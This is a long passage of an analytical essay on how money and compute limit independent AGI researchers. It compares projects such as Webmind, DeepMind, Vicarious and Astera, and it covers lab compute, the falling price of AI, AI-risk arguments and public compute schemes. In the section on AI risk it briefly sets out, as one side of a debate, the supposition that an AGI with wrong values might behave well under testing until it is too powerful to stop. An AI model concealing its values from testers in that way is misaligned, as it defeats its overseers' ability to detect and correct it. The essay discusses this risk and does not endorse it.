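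1. The program looks at the screen and estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring.
2. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.
3. It stores what happened, then practises on a random selection of stored moments.
4. It adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the points it actually received plus those it now expects.

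The same program could learn several games, and anyone could see whether its score was rising. OpenCog had no such result to show after two or three years.

DeepMind still needed much more money. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, and that growing financial constraints led to its sale. Hodson's sources, however, remembered the company having plenty of cash. Google's wealth was attractive in both accounts, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million.

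DeepMind's famous results came later. In 2017 alone it spent £200 million on staff, about ten times the cost of Goertzel's whole plan, and made a loss of £282 million. In Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis was asked whether it mattered that the work had taken place in a company. He replied that it needed a lot of computers, so "why not tap into private sector". DeepMind is good evidence that AGI research needs money, but also that a small first investment can be enough to attract the rest of it.

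### How far the comparison can be trusted

Investors and governments choose AGI projects for their promise, their founders or their politics. Funded projects that do well may therefore have been better from the start, and if they do badly, the funders may have passed over a stronger design. A fair experiment would give the same sum to projects chosen at random and compare them with similar projects that got nothing.

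Webmind's funding was a little closer to chance, because investors during the internet bubble were willing to back almost anything that sounded clever. But its team had about three years and used computers from 2001, while Numenta has had two decades, and the Human Brain Project had hundreds of scientists who mostly worked on things other than AGI. These differences would make the projects hard to compare even if their budgets were put on a common scale.

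Five projects are also a small sample. If each had an independent 45 percent chance of building AGI, all five would still fail about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so their failure can't rule out fairly good odds. It does count against very high odds, since at 80 percent all five would fail only about one time in 3,000.

DeepMind and Vicarious are probably the most informative pair to compare. Both started in 2010, took ideas from the brain, aimed at general intelligence and received money from Thiel or his venture fund. Vicarious raised a lot of money and went 12 years without needing a corporate owner, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their results to a lack of early funding. DeepMind's networks learned most of what they needed from experience and could use the compute Google later supplied, whereas Vicarious relied more on structure its designers had built in.

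Even this pair is not a clean test, because the companies differed in their leaders, staff and luck. DeepMind is also in the comparison only because it became famous. Its judgement was not always good. According to the LessWrong review, it underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

### New money for alternatives

In 2026 some funders again decided that the mainstream was too narrow. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the effort more than $1 billion over the next decade, funded by the Astera Institute. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, co-founded the institute. He thinks the field's focus on transformers may lead it to settle for a good method and miss a better one. George's team will work with neuroscientists under Doris Tsao and try to build systems that learn continuously, plan far ahead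 and need few examples.

Astera seems to have designed the arrangement to avoid what went wrong at Webmind and Vicarious. Astera's *Neuro-AI* says that its researchers do not have to secure funding, make a profit or publish results. They also have access to a lot of compute. However, the $1 billion is still only a commitment. McCaleb has pledged another $600 million to neuroscience, and the two pledges total about 41 percent of his estimated $3.9 billion fortune, much of which is in a volatile asset.

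Yann LeCun found even faster support. After leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, he founded AMI, which raised about $1 billion in its first round, according to the same Forbes article. AMI works on world models, which represent how an environment behaves so that a system can predict the results of its actions. LeCun had once depended on an official willing to fight for a $2 million grant, but by 2026 he could raise about 500 times as much for another idea that most of the industry was not pursuing.

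These sums go to people with outstanding records at famous institutions. George had co-founded two AI companies and worked at DeepMind, and LeCun had helped to create modern deep learning. Funders evidently did not require success at building AGI, since neither Numenta nor Vicarious had achieved it. One failed company does not seem to disqualify a founder either, as Hassabis's career shows. People outside these men's own circle already admired their work. An independent researcher with an equally good idea but no such record would have to persuade funders with the idea alone.

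Independent researchers can apply to Astera's residency programme, which supports people with early-stage projects, including ones outside conventional research. McCaleb has invited applications in neuroscience and AI. The selectors will still have to recognise a good unfamiliar idea, which reviewers find difficult.

George hopes to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026, close to the 33 that Goertzel wanted. But if Astera spends its $1 billion evenly, George will have about $100 million a year, 20 times Goertzel's budget, and will not need to sell products. His design is not CogPrime, so his results will not show whether Goertzel was right. But his project will be a much better test than Webmind was of what a small team with an unorthodox idea can do when it has both money and time.

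## How wide the gap is in 2026 and whether compute is the main constraint

Astera's promised $100 million a year would be a large sum for an unorthodox AGI project but a small one for a frontier lab. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends the cost of Goertzel's five-year plan in less than six hours.

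Frontier labs also use their compute to serve customers, so their total spending on it exaggerates the gap between their researchers and independent ones. Comparing the compute each researcher can use is fairer.

### Chips per researcher

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five labs were using at the end of 2025:

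| Lab | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because labs rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the team often has to infer computing power from electricity or spending, and that some of its inputs are partly guesses. The five medians total 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 36 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world.

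OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, as an independent researcher would. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. If 2,000 researchers (an assumed number) shared the research half equally, each would have about 435 H100s. The real shares are surely unequal, since a large training run uses many chips at once.

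Academics have far less compute than industrial labs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*. The typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time. Only 10 percent had access to Nvidia's H100s, and many used the A100, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's speed. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting compute.

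Nobody seems to have surveyed how much compute independent researchers have, but the cost of renting it is easy to estimate. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, $20,000 of savings would rent one H100 for about 11 months.

| Researcher | Compute | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher, late 2025 | An equal share of the research half | 435 |
| Typical academic, 2024 | Four A100s, for days at a time | 1.3 |
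| Independent with $20,000 | One rented H100 for 11 months | 1 |

So a determined person with savings can have about as much compute as a typical academic, at least for a year. The academic can expect similar access the following year and also draws a salary. The large gap in compute is between frontier labs and everyone else, more than 300-fold in this rough comparison.

Resources also vary widely between universities. One of Khandelwal's respondents was looking forward to a Swiss programme with 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 graphics processors per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending at the 90th percentile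 of PhD-granting computing departments in the United States rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

Small amounts of compute are still useful. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on several sets of chips to estimate how long academics would need to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers had used 64 processors for three days. Four A100s would take 41 days with standard settings but 18 days with the best settings the team found. Two gaming cards in a $4,000 machine would take about 108 days. Four H100s would take eight days and cost $1,920 at $2.50 per chip per hour. An independent researcher could therefore test an idea on a model of this size, although it would be far smaller than frontier models.

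### Who trains the models and who writes the papers

Academics were complaining about this gap before ChatGPT existed. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It treated AlexNet's 2012 victory as a surprise that made graphics processors important to AI, and used conferences in other areas of computer science to estimate what would have happened without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

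Ahmed and Wahed attributed the pattern to a "compute divide". Their analysis of the papers' wording supports this, but large firms also had private data and were hiring professors away from universities, which could explain part of the pattern.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter by training compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only industry researchers produced about 81 percent.

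Industry's lead in notable models of all sizes has grown. Stanford HAI counts 95 such models for 2025: 87 from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations, and one from academia alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95.

The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were highly cited. Because the list includes only models, it would leave out important ideas such as Muon, Keller Jordan's training method.

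Academics still write most papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 of these papers from 2022 to 2024. Of those, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. Another 239, less than 4 percent, came from everyone else, including hospitals and independent researchers.

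The median accepted paper used four GPUs, which matches Khandelwal's survey. Academics can manage with so few because they mostly study or adapt models that others trained. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers that used more compute tended to get more citations. The link was modest for the number of processors and stronger for their combined speed. Well-equipped institutions also have famous names and useful contacts, so compute may not be the reason. The advantage is not guaranteed, according to the title of a later study of language-technology papers, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

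### What researchers said they lacked

Comparing chips per person shows how unequal the field is, but not whether researchers need chips more than anything else. In *Resource Democratization*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in the United States about this.

The survey used 27,172 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences while at an American institution, plus 3,894 from LinkedIn to reach more people in industry. Most of the survey went out in June 2022, and it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed it, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

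Respondents rated what had mattered to their most significant project of the past five years. They also chose what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled:

| Resource | Very or extremely important to the project | First priority for a doubled budget |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 90% | 52% |
| Compute | 52% | About 20% |
| Data | 51% | About 20% |

The respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. A shortage of compute had led 76 percent to revise a project at least sometimes in the previous two years, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

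Academics were no more worried than industry researchers about future access to compute, and reported similar numbers of processor-hours for their most compute-intensive project. Processor-hours count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so the two groups could still have used different amounts of compute. However, academics more often said that their needs had outgrown their access.

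The survey has other weaknesses. If Gelles and colleagues wrote to everyone on their lists, fewer than 2 percent replied. The answers also predate ChatGPT's release by five months, and that release drew many more researchers towards large models. At the eight conferences Hao studied, the share of accepted papers on foundation models rose from 2 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024.

Gelles and Kinoshita had expected compute to be the main constraint. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, they suggest that academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that needed little of it, and so no longer felt the shortage.

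If they are right, people who use little compute should worry about it less than people who use a lot. The survey found this, and academics who already used a lot were the most worried. Academics should also have moved away from subjects that came to need more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found such a pattern in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. When compute-related words became 10 percent more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73 percent, and by 2.76 percent in language modelling.

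In a survey of academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 66 percent rated their institution's machines 3 or lower out of 5, and most said they would have run more expensive experiments if they could. But the researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and people dissatisfied with their compute may have been more likely to respond.

One of Gelles's respondents described adapting this way, by "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". The respondent added that such projects could fill several lifetimes, which suggests that the results may also reflect how many good research questions never needed much compute. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a National Science Foundation workshop report, similarly predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of processors for weeks, while many will need four to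 eight.

Both explanations are probably true of some people. To find out how many, someone would have to give randomly chosen researchers extra compute and see whether they changed subject. Until then, the survey is good evidence that most established researchers could work productively with the compute they had in 2022, but not that the shortage did no harm. For example, someone who gave up on building new kinds of language model in 2019 could truthfully have said in 2022 that compute was not a problem.

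### The people nobody asked

None of these surveys sampled independent researchers. Gelles and colleagues drew their list from people with an American institution on a paper or an AI job in industry. Khandelwal and colleagues targeted academics. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, but they recruited partly through university mailing lists and report results only for academic and industry authors. All three surveys missed anyone who had already given up on research.

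The survey's question about a doubled budget would not have applied to Arnaudov, who had no budget to double. Goertzel would have been in the survey's majority, since in 2010 he planned to spend at least 86 percent of his money on things other than computers.

Time may be a greater constraint than hardware or colleagues for someone with a day job. Allen and Taufer think professors are also short of time because competing for funding takes so much work. The National Science Foundation funded 26 percent of applications in one year and 19 percent in the next, so a professor with average odds now needs about five applications to win a grant, up from about four. Independent researchers may avoid some of this paperwork, but they usually have to spend the time earning a living.

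### When compute does the work of staff

The Georgetown survey treated talent and compute as separate things to buy, which made sense in 2022. A laboratory can now use compute for some of the work that would otherwise require staff, because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) write code, run experiments and monitor training runs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 220 working days, those rates come to:

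| OpenAI researcher | AI use per day | Per year | Researchers that $5 million a year would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $2,400 | $528,000 | 9 |
| Heaviest users | $23,000 | $5.06 million | Not quite 1 |

Goertzel's yearly budget of $5 million covers everything, including $130,000 for each employee. The AI that a median OpenAI researcher uses costs about four times that much per year. Providing the same amount of AI to all 33 people in his plan would cost $17.4 million a year. An independent researcher with $20,000 could match the median researcher's AI use for eight working days.

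List prices make the gap look larger than it is, because OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models. Its researchers also have little reason to economise if they do not pay for their own use. But *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. More output does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and several of the research team work for OpenAI, which sells AI agents.

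The agents are useful but unreliable. According to Udinmwen, they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for running finished models. At the 46 percent rate, an agent given ten three-hour tasks would finish four or five of them, saving the researcher about 14 hours minus the time spent checking which ones it got right.

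Most respondents to the Georgetown survey wanted people more than chips. In 2026, however, a laboratory with enough chips can use them to do some of the work those people would have done, so a shortage of compute is also partly a shortage of labour.

A researcher working alone may gain more from a first AI agent than OpenAI gains from its thousandth. Arnaudov spent years looking for partners, and Goertzel wanted ten programmers just for the AI part of CogPrime. An agent that finishes half of its tasks would have helped either of them a great deal, though it would not have shown whether their theories were right.

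### Models that outsiders cannot use

Some models are not available to outsiders at any price. OpenAI used an internal model more capable than Astra to generate its Navier–Stokes proof, so its own researchers had a better tool than its customers did. Outsiders can't easily measure how long such a lead usually lasts.

Developers also restrict what people can do with the models they release. Of the 95 models that Stanford HAI classed as notable in 2025, developers offered 45 through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests and receive answers but doesn't give them the model itself. Developers withheld the training code for 80 models and made it fully open source for only four.

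An API is enough for someone who wants help with programming or mathematics, but a researcher who wants to replace a model's memory or study how it learns needs open weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in foundation-model papers.

Frontier labs make some exceptions for researchers. *After the Award* (2026) lists several schemes, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's plan for teams of scientists. These may reduce a researcher's bill, but they do not provide access to models a lab keeps for internal use.

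### How long outsiders have to wait

Once an AI capability is on the market, its price falls very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The price fell about 750-fold, while the average decline of 13-fold a year would have reduced it only about 47-fold in 18 months.

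Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Another study found that token prices (the charge for each fragment of text) fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year for a fixed level of performance.

These rates can show how long an outsider has to wait. Suppose a lab spends R times as much on AI as the outsider, and the price of a given capability falls f-fold each year. The outsider can afford what the lab buys today after t years, where

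t = ln R / ln f

The table compares a median OpenAI researcher's $528,000 a year with two smaller budgets. The top row uses Cottier and colleagues' assumption that raw computing power per dollar improves by 38 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in price | What it measures | Wait with $20,000 a year | Wait with $2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38-fold | Raw computing power | 10.2 years | 17.3 years |
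| 3.23-fold | AI on the harder mathematics benchmark | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 13-fold | AI on Roodman's five benchmarks | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 24.5-fold | AI on the easier mathematics benchmark | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

At Roodman's rate, someone with $20,000 a year could buy the same amount and quality of AI work in early 2028 as an OpenAI researcher uses now. By then the OpenAI researcher will have something better, so if both budgets stay the same, the outsider stays about 16 months behind. If the lab triples its spending every year, the outsider's wait to match what the lab currently uses grows by about five months each year. OpenAI plans to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

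A person with savings can therefore realistically catch up with last year's frontier, but not reach the current one. A researcher with an idea that nobody else is pursuing can wait 16 months for better tools, but one who wants to beat the labs to a result probably cannot. The wait is thus more of a problem for Arnaudov's hope of getting credit than for Goertzel's hope of finishing a design.

Which row of the table applies also depends on the design. Goertzel's programmers can use cheap agents to write code for Hyperon, so that part of the work gets cheaper at the faster rates. Running Hyperon takes raw computing power, which gets cheaper much more slowly. A project that cannot build on existing models benefits only partly from their falling price.

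### What outsiders have done with public models

Outsiders have come close to the frontier on some fixed tests. The winning ARC-AGI-2 program of 2026 finished less than five points behind GPT-6.2, but the two were scored on different sets of puzzles, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. The run that Frieder described would cost $48, assuming a rate of one dollar an hour for each graphics card. That figure excludes what Alibaba spent training the open-weight language model used in the entry.

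Choosing data carefully can also help a nonprofit like the Allen Institute for AI, which has much more money than a hobbyist. Stanford HAI reports that the institute's open 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3.1 Think, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train. The result doesn't show that the models are equal on other tasks, and xAI had released Grok 4 months earlier.

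Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the performance of frontier models by a year or less. Someone who owns such a card can run these models as often as they like for the price of electricity, without anyone's permission.

Leads at the frontier are short. Zeng and colleagues trained nothing, so they had to pay only for using GPT-5.6 Sol, but their lead on the ARC-AGI-3 games lasted about two months.

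Researchers who start from scratch are much further behind. Vakde's and Jolicoeur-Martineau's small networks both scored below 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The entry Frieder described scored more than ten times as high in a run that cost less than Jolicoeur-Martineau's, but it built on an existing language model. Wang's NARS and most other designs from the AGI community have no such starting point.

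## Whether the gap should be closed

Not everyone wants independent AGI researchers to have more money. When Goertzel published his $25 million plan in October 2010, an anonymous reader was glad that OpenCog lacked proper funding. The reader wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a self-improving machine safe, so faster progress would only bring the end of the world closer. Goertzel found it unfortunate that most of the comments were about the risk that he would blow up the world.

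If that reader was right, the shortage of money protected everyone, and even a researcher with a sound design and a fair complaint would have a weak claim to funding.

### The argument under Goertzel's post

The anonymous comments relied on essays by Yudkowsky. Their argument was roughly this:

1. An AGI that can improve its own design might become far more capable than people very quickly, so nobody could correct it afterwards.
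2. Human values have many parts, and a future that lacks even one of them could be worthless.
3. An AGI with the wrong values might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so tests would not reveal the fault.
4. Developers therefore have to solve the safety problem before they get close to a working AGI.

Goertzel thought it fanciful that anyone would solve the problem by theory alone, without building and studying early systems. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind picked at random would be unlikely to care about people, but Goertzel thought this did not apply to his plan, which was to design an AGI with good values and then teach it. He also thought human values were robust, so that if one were lost, the others would give rise to something similar. He considered delay dangerous too, because some other technology might destroy humanity before a helpful AGI could prevent it.

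Another reader added that if well-meaning people failed to build AGI for lack of funding, someone worse might build it first. This is a good reason to fund Goertzel only if he was ahead of such people, which nobody could tell in 2010.

Goertzel was right that the commenters had not shown disaster to be nearly certain. One of the essays they recommended mostly referred to a longer argument spread over dozens of other posts. But a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough to make most people hesitate to provide funding, and nothing Goertzel wrote in reply ruled out a risk that high.

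The two sides were once closer. According to Goertzel, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) funded the first version of OpenCog but stopped after the institute's management changed.

### Goertzel's case for open, decentralised AGI

Goertzel now bases his case on who would control the technology. In his 2026 appeal for OpenBGI, he writes that nobody should trust any one party, including him, with the first human-level machine. He wants people to develop AGI as they developed Linux and the internet, in the open and without a single owner. He accepts that open development has risks, but thinks secretive companies in an arms race between states are much more dangerous.

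His main reason is that if one faction can capture AGI, one almost certainly will. He cites OpenAI, where he thinks the nonprofit lost control to investors. He does not think good founders can resist that pressure for long. OpenBGI would therefore have a foundation with permanent control over the mission and the code, and a separate company for business. He also expects openness to help sales, because a government or drug company will hesitate to depend on a system that it can't inspect and that a takeover could redirect.

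In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who is much more worried about AGI, Goertzel said he expects the greatest danger between the first human-level AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, when people will try to use AGI for their own ends (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*). He sees two realistic options for that period: many groups in many countries each having an AGI, or "Trump, Xi Jinping, and Putin each controlling a big early-stage AGI". He would like a wise world government to set the pace, but does not expect one.

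Shapira could not see how a world of many superhuman AIs would stay in balance. Goertzel answered that such systems could share parts of their minds directly and would find cooperation more efficient than fighting. But his answer applies to the period after superintelligence. He suspects that a rogue system is more likely before then, when he wants many groups to have AGI.

He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI, built in the right way, would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself. But he concedes that he has tried to convince himself that a malicious one would become kind, and so far has failed. The values an AGI starts with therefore matter a great deal, and open development lets many more people choose them. This seems to me the weakest point in his case, which holds up only if the average outsider would choose better than the few governments and companies that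 would otherwise decide.

When asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AGI research, Goertzel said yes, because he thinks his own group will reach AGI first. Anyone who doubts that prediction because of his past forecasts has less reason to agree with his answer.

### Other reasons to share resources

A person can reject Goertzel's plan and still want outsiders to have more resources. Frontier labs no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest models, and they have an interest in interpreting ambiguous safety test results in their own favor. Independent critics need access to the models and enough compute to run their own tests.

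With more sources of support, a mistake by any one funder would also do less harm. LeCun and Ng's grant depended on one official. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of backing a strange idea that turns out to be right. With one funder, the idea will probably go unfunded. With ten who decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The fairness argument is that someone born in Plovdiv or Lagos should not need a visa, a rich employer and a famous university to take part in work that will affect everyone. I find this convincing for taking part in research and decisions about it. I find it less convincing for building AGI, because a mistake by any builder would also harm people in Plovdiv and Lagos.

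The gap also raises a concern about power. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and whoever controls the most capable systems may gain influence that voters and courts can't easily check. Small grants could help outsiders learn to understand these systems without depending on the owners for a living, though they would not change who owns the machines.

### More groups, more chances of a mistake

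The calculation that favours many funders also works against many builders. If n groups can each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent chance p of making a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Having more groups makes it more likely that a good idea finds a backer, but also that a careless team causes a catastrophe. If each group independently has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one group does is about 5 percent with five groups and 63 percent with a hundred. Fewer groups are also easier to govern, since inspectors can visit five companies but not the flats of 5,000 independent researchers.

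The formula assumes that nobody can contain a mistake. Goertzel would reply that a hundred groups could restrain one rogue group, but nobody could restrain a single dominant power. The formula also counts only groups that could build such a system. A team with Goertzel's 2010 budget couldn't train anything like today's leading models, so it adds to the risk only if its design works on modest hardware.

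Independent AGI researchers are therefore dangerous mainly if they are right about their designs. Someone who thinks CogPrime was hopeless may consider a funded OpenCog a waste of money, but has little reason to fear it. The anonymous commenters deserve more serious attention from anyone who finds Goertzel's technical case convincing.

Having only a few AGI developers makes them easier to govern, but this helps only if governments do govern them. If governments are unwilling to restrain a handful of powerful companies, or want the most powerful AGI for themselves, having so few developers makes matters worse.

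### Proposals to limit small-scale research

Some people would go beyond refusing to fund outsiders. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

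In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement with a somewhat looser limit on hardware. Owners would have to place any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s under monitoring. The agreement would also restrict training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations in a training run | Proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No special monitoring | Pythia-1B, about 2 × 10²¹ |
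| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Permitted with monitoring | GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ |

No government has adopted either proposal. The hardware limits would hardly affect most independent researchers. Someone who spent $20,000 renting one H100 for 11 months, and ran it at 40 percent of its rated speed, could do about 1.1 × 10²² operations. That total would barely reach the monitored range, and only if all the operations went into a single run.

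The limits on research would matter far more. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, likely including work on better training methods. Keller Jordan developed Muon on eight H100s, which would be legal to own under both proposals, but the research ban could still cover Muon because it makes training more efficient. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the proposed agreement, had found that about half the methods he studied would have been possible on eight H100s. A limit on chips alone would not stop that work, which explains why the proposals go further.

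A ban would take away the kind of work independent researchers can best afford. It would also be hard to enforce, because no inspector could notice a 67-cent experiment on a gaming card. It would work mainly by stopping people from publishing and from getting jobs based on their results. This would immediately affect outsiders who want recognition, but might not affect those who are happy to work in secret.

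### What public compute offers

Governments have mostly gone the other way and expanded public compute, computing power that they pay for and allot to researchers. Other help comes from donors, volunteers and the AI companies:

| Route | What it provides | Access for a person with no institution |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Compute, models and other tools for 12 months | No |
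| British AI Research Resource, Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | Only through an organisation, such as one's own company |
| European AI Factories | From short trials to more than 50,000 GPU hours | Probably only through an organisation |
| Volunteer groups with donated compute | A share in the group's projects | Yes, if the group accepts the person's help |
| Distributed training | A chance to contribute machines to a joint model | Yes, but the organisers choose the model |
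| Safety grants and fellowships | Salary, compute or model credits | Yes, mostly for safety research |

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. These figures measure participation in the programme, not what people discovered with it.

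NSF is making the programme permanent, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run a national portal, train users and coordinate compute suppliers. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs.

None of this helps somebody who works alone. According to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), only US-based researchers and educators at American institutions can apply under the pilot. Start-ups and small businesses need federal grants to qualify, so setting up a company is not enough. NAIRR does not consider requests from a personal email address such as Gmail.

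Britain's rules are easier to satisfy. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives each successful project up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. That is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for the three months. At $2.50 an hour, it is worth $25,000, more than our determined person's entire savings of $20,000. Projects that use over 90 percent of their hours can request another 50 percent.

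The page mentions "individual research", but the lead applicant needs a contract with an organisation and an official email address. UKRI accepts registered businesses of any size, so an independent researcher could apply through a one-person company. The company would then have to pay part of the cost:

1. For a feasibility study by a very small firm, the free compute can make up at most 70 percent of the project's eligible costs.
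2. If UKRI valued the compute at $25,000, the project would have to cost at least $35,700, of which the firm would pay $10,700.
3. For experimental development, which is closer to making a product, the limit is 45 percent. The firm's share would rise to $30,600.

Universities do not have to contribute in this way. UKRI's November 2025 guidance also reserved fundamental research for research organisations, so a one-person company with a new theory of mind would have had to present the theory as something more practical.

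UKRI's selection method is better for newcomers. Staff give each application a light review and sort it into one of three tiers. They then award hours partly at random within the upper tiers, and first-time users get priority in the top tier. Since reviewers tend to mark down very unfamiliar proposals, some randomness may help an outsider. But the reviewers also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities, which is hard for the designer of a cognitive architecture to answer.

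The first official evaluation was favourable. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities used the service for 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. The government commissioned the evaluation, and users of a free service have reason to praise it, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would have achieved without it. The evaluators also found early signs that demand was reaching capacity. One cause is a government venture fund that gives compute to start-ups. One of its calls offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, up to 140 times a Gateway award.

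European rules vary with the size of the request. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists a "Playground" for small firms, start-ups and beginners, with access within two working days. A "Fast Lane" serves medium-sized requests from small firms, and a third route covers projects needing more than 50,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's science call is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and industry in the European Union and associated countries. LUMI, a participating supercomputing centre, describes the applicants as organisations. Arnaudov was trying to start a company in 2010. If he had one now, he could probably use the Playground from Plovdiv.

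Public compute therefore mostly helps people who already have an employer, or enough money to provide what an employer would. Access is also restricted by country, so it does little for an independent researcher in India or Nigeria. The supply is also small. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, so even 20 such machines would provide only about 6 percent of OpenAI's total.

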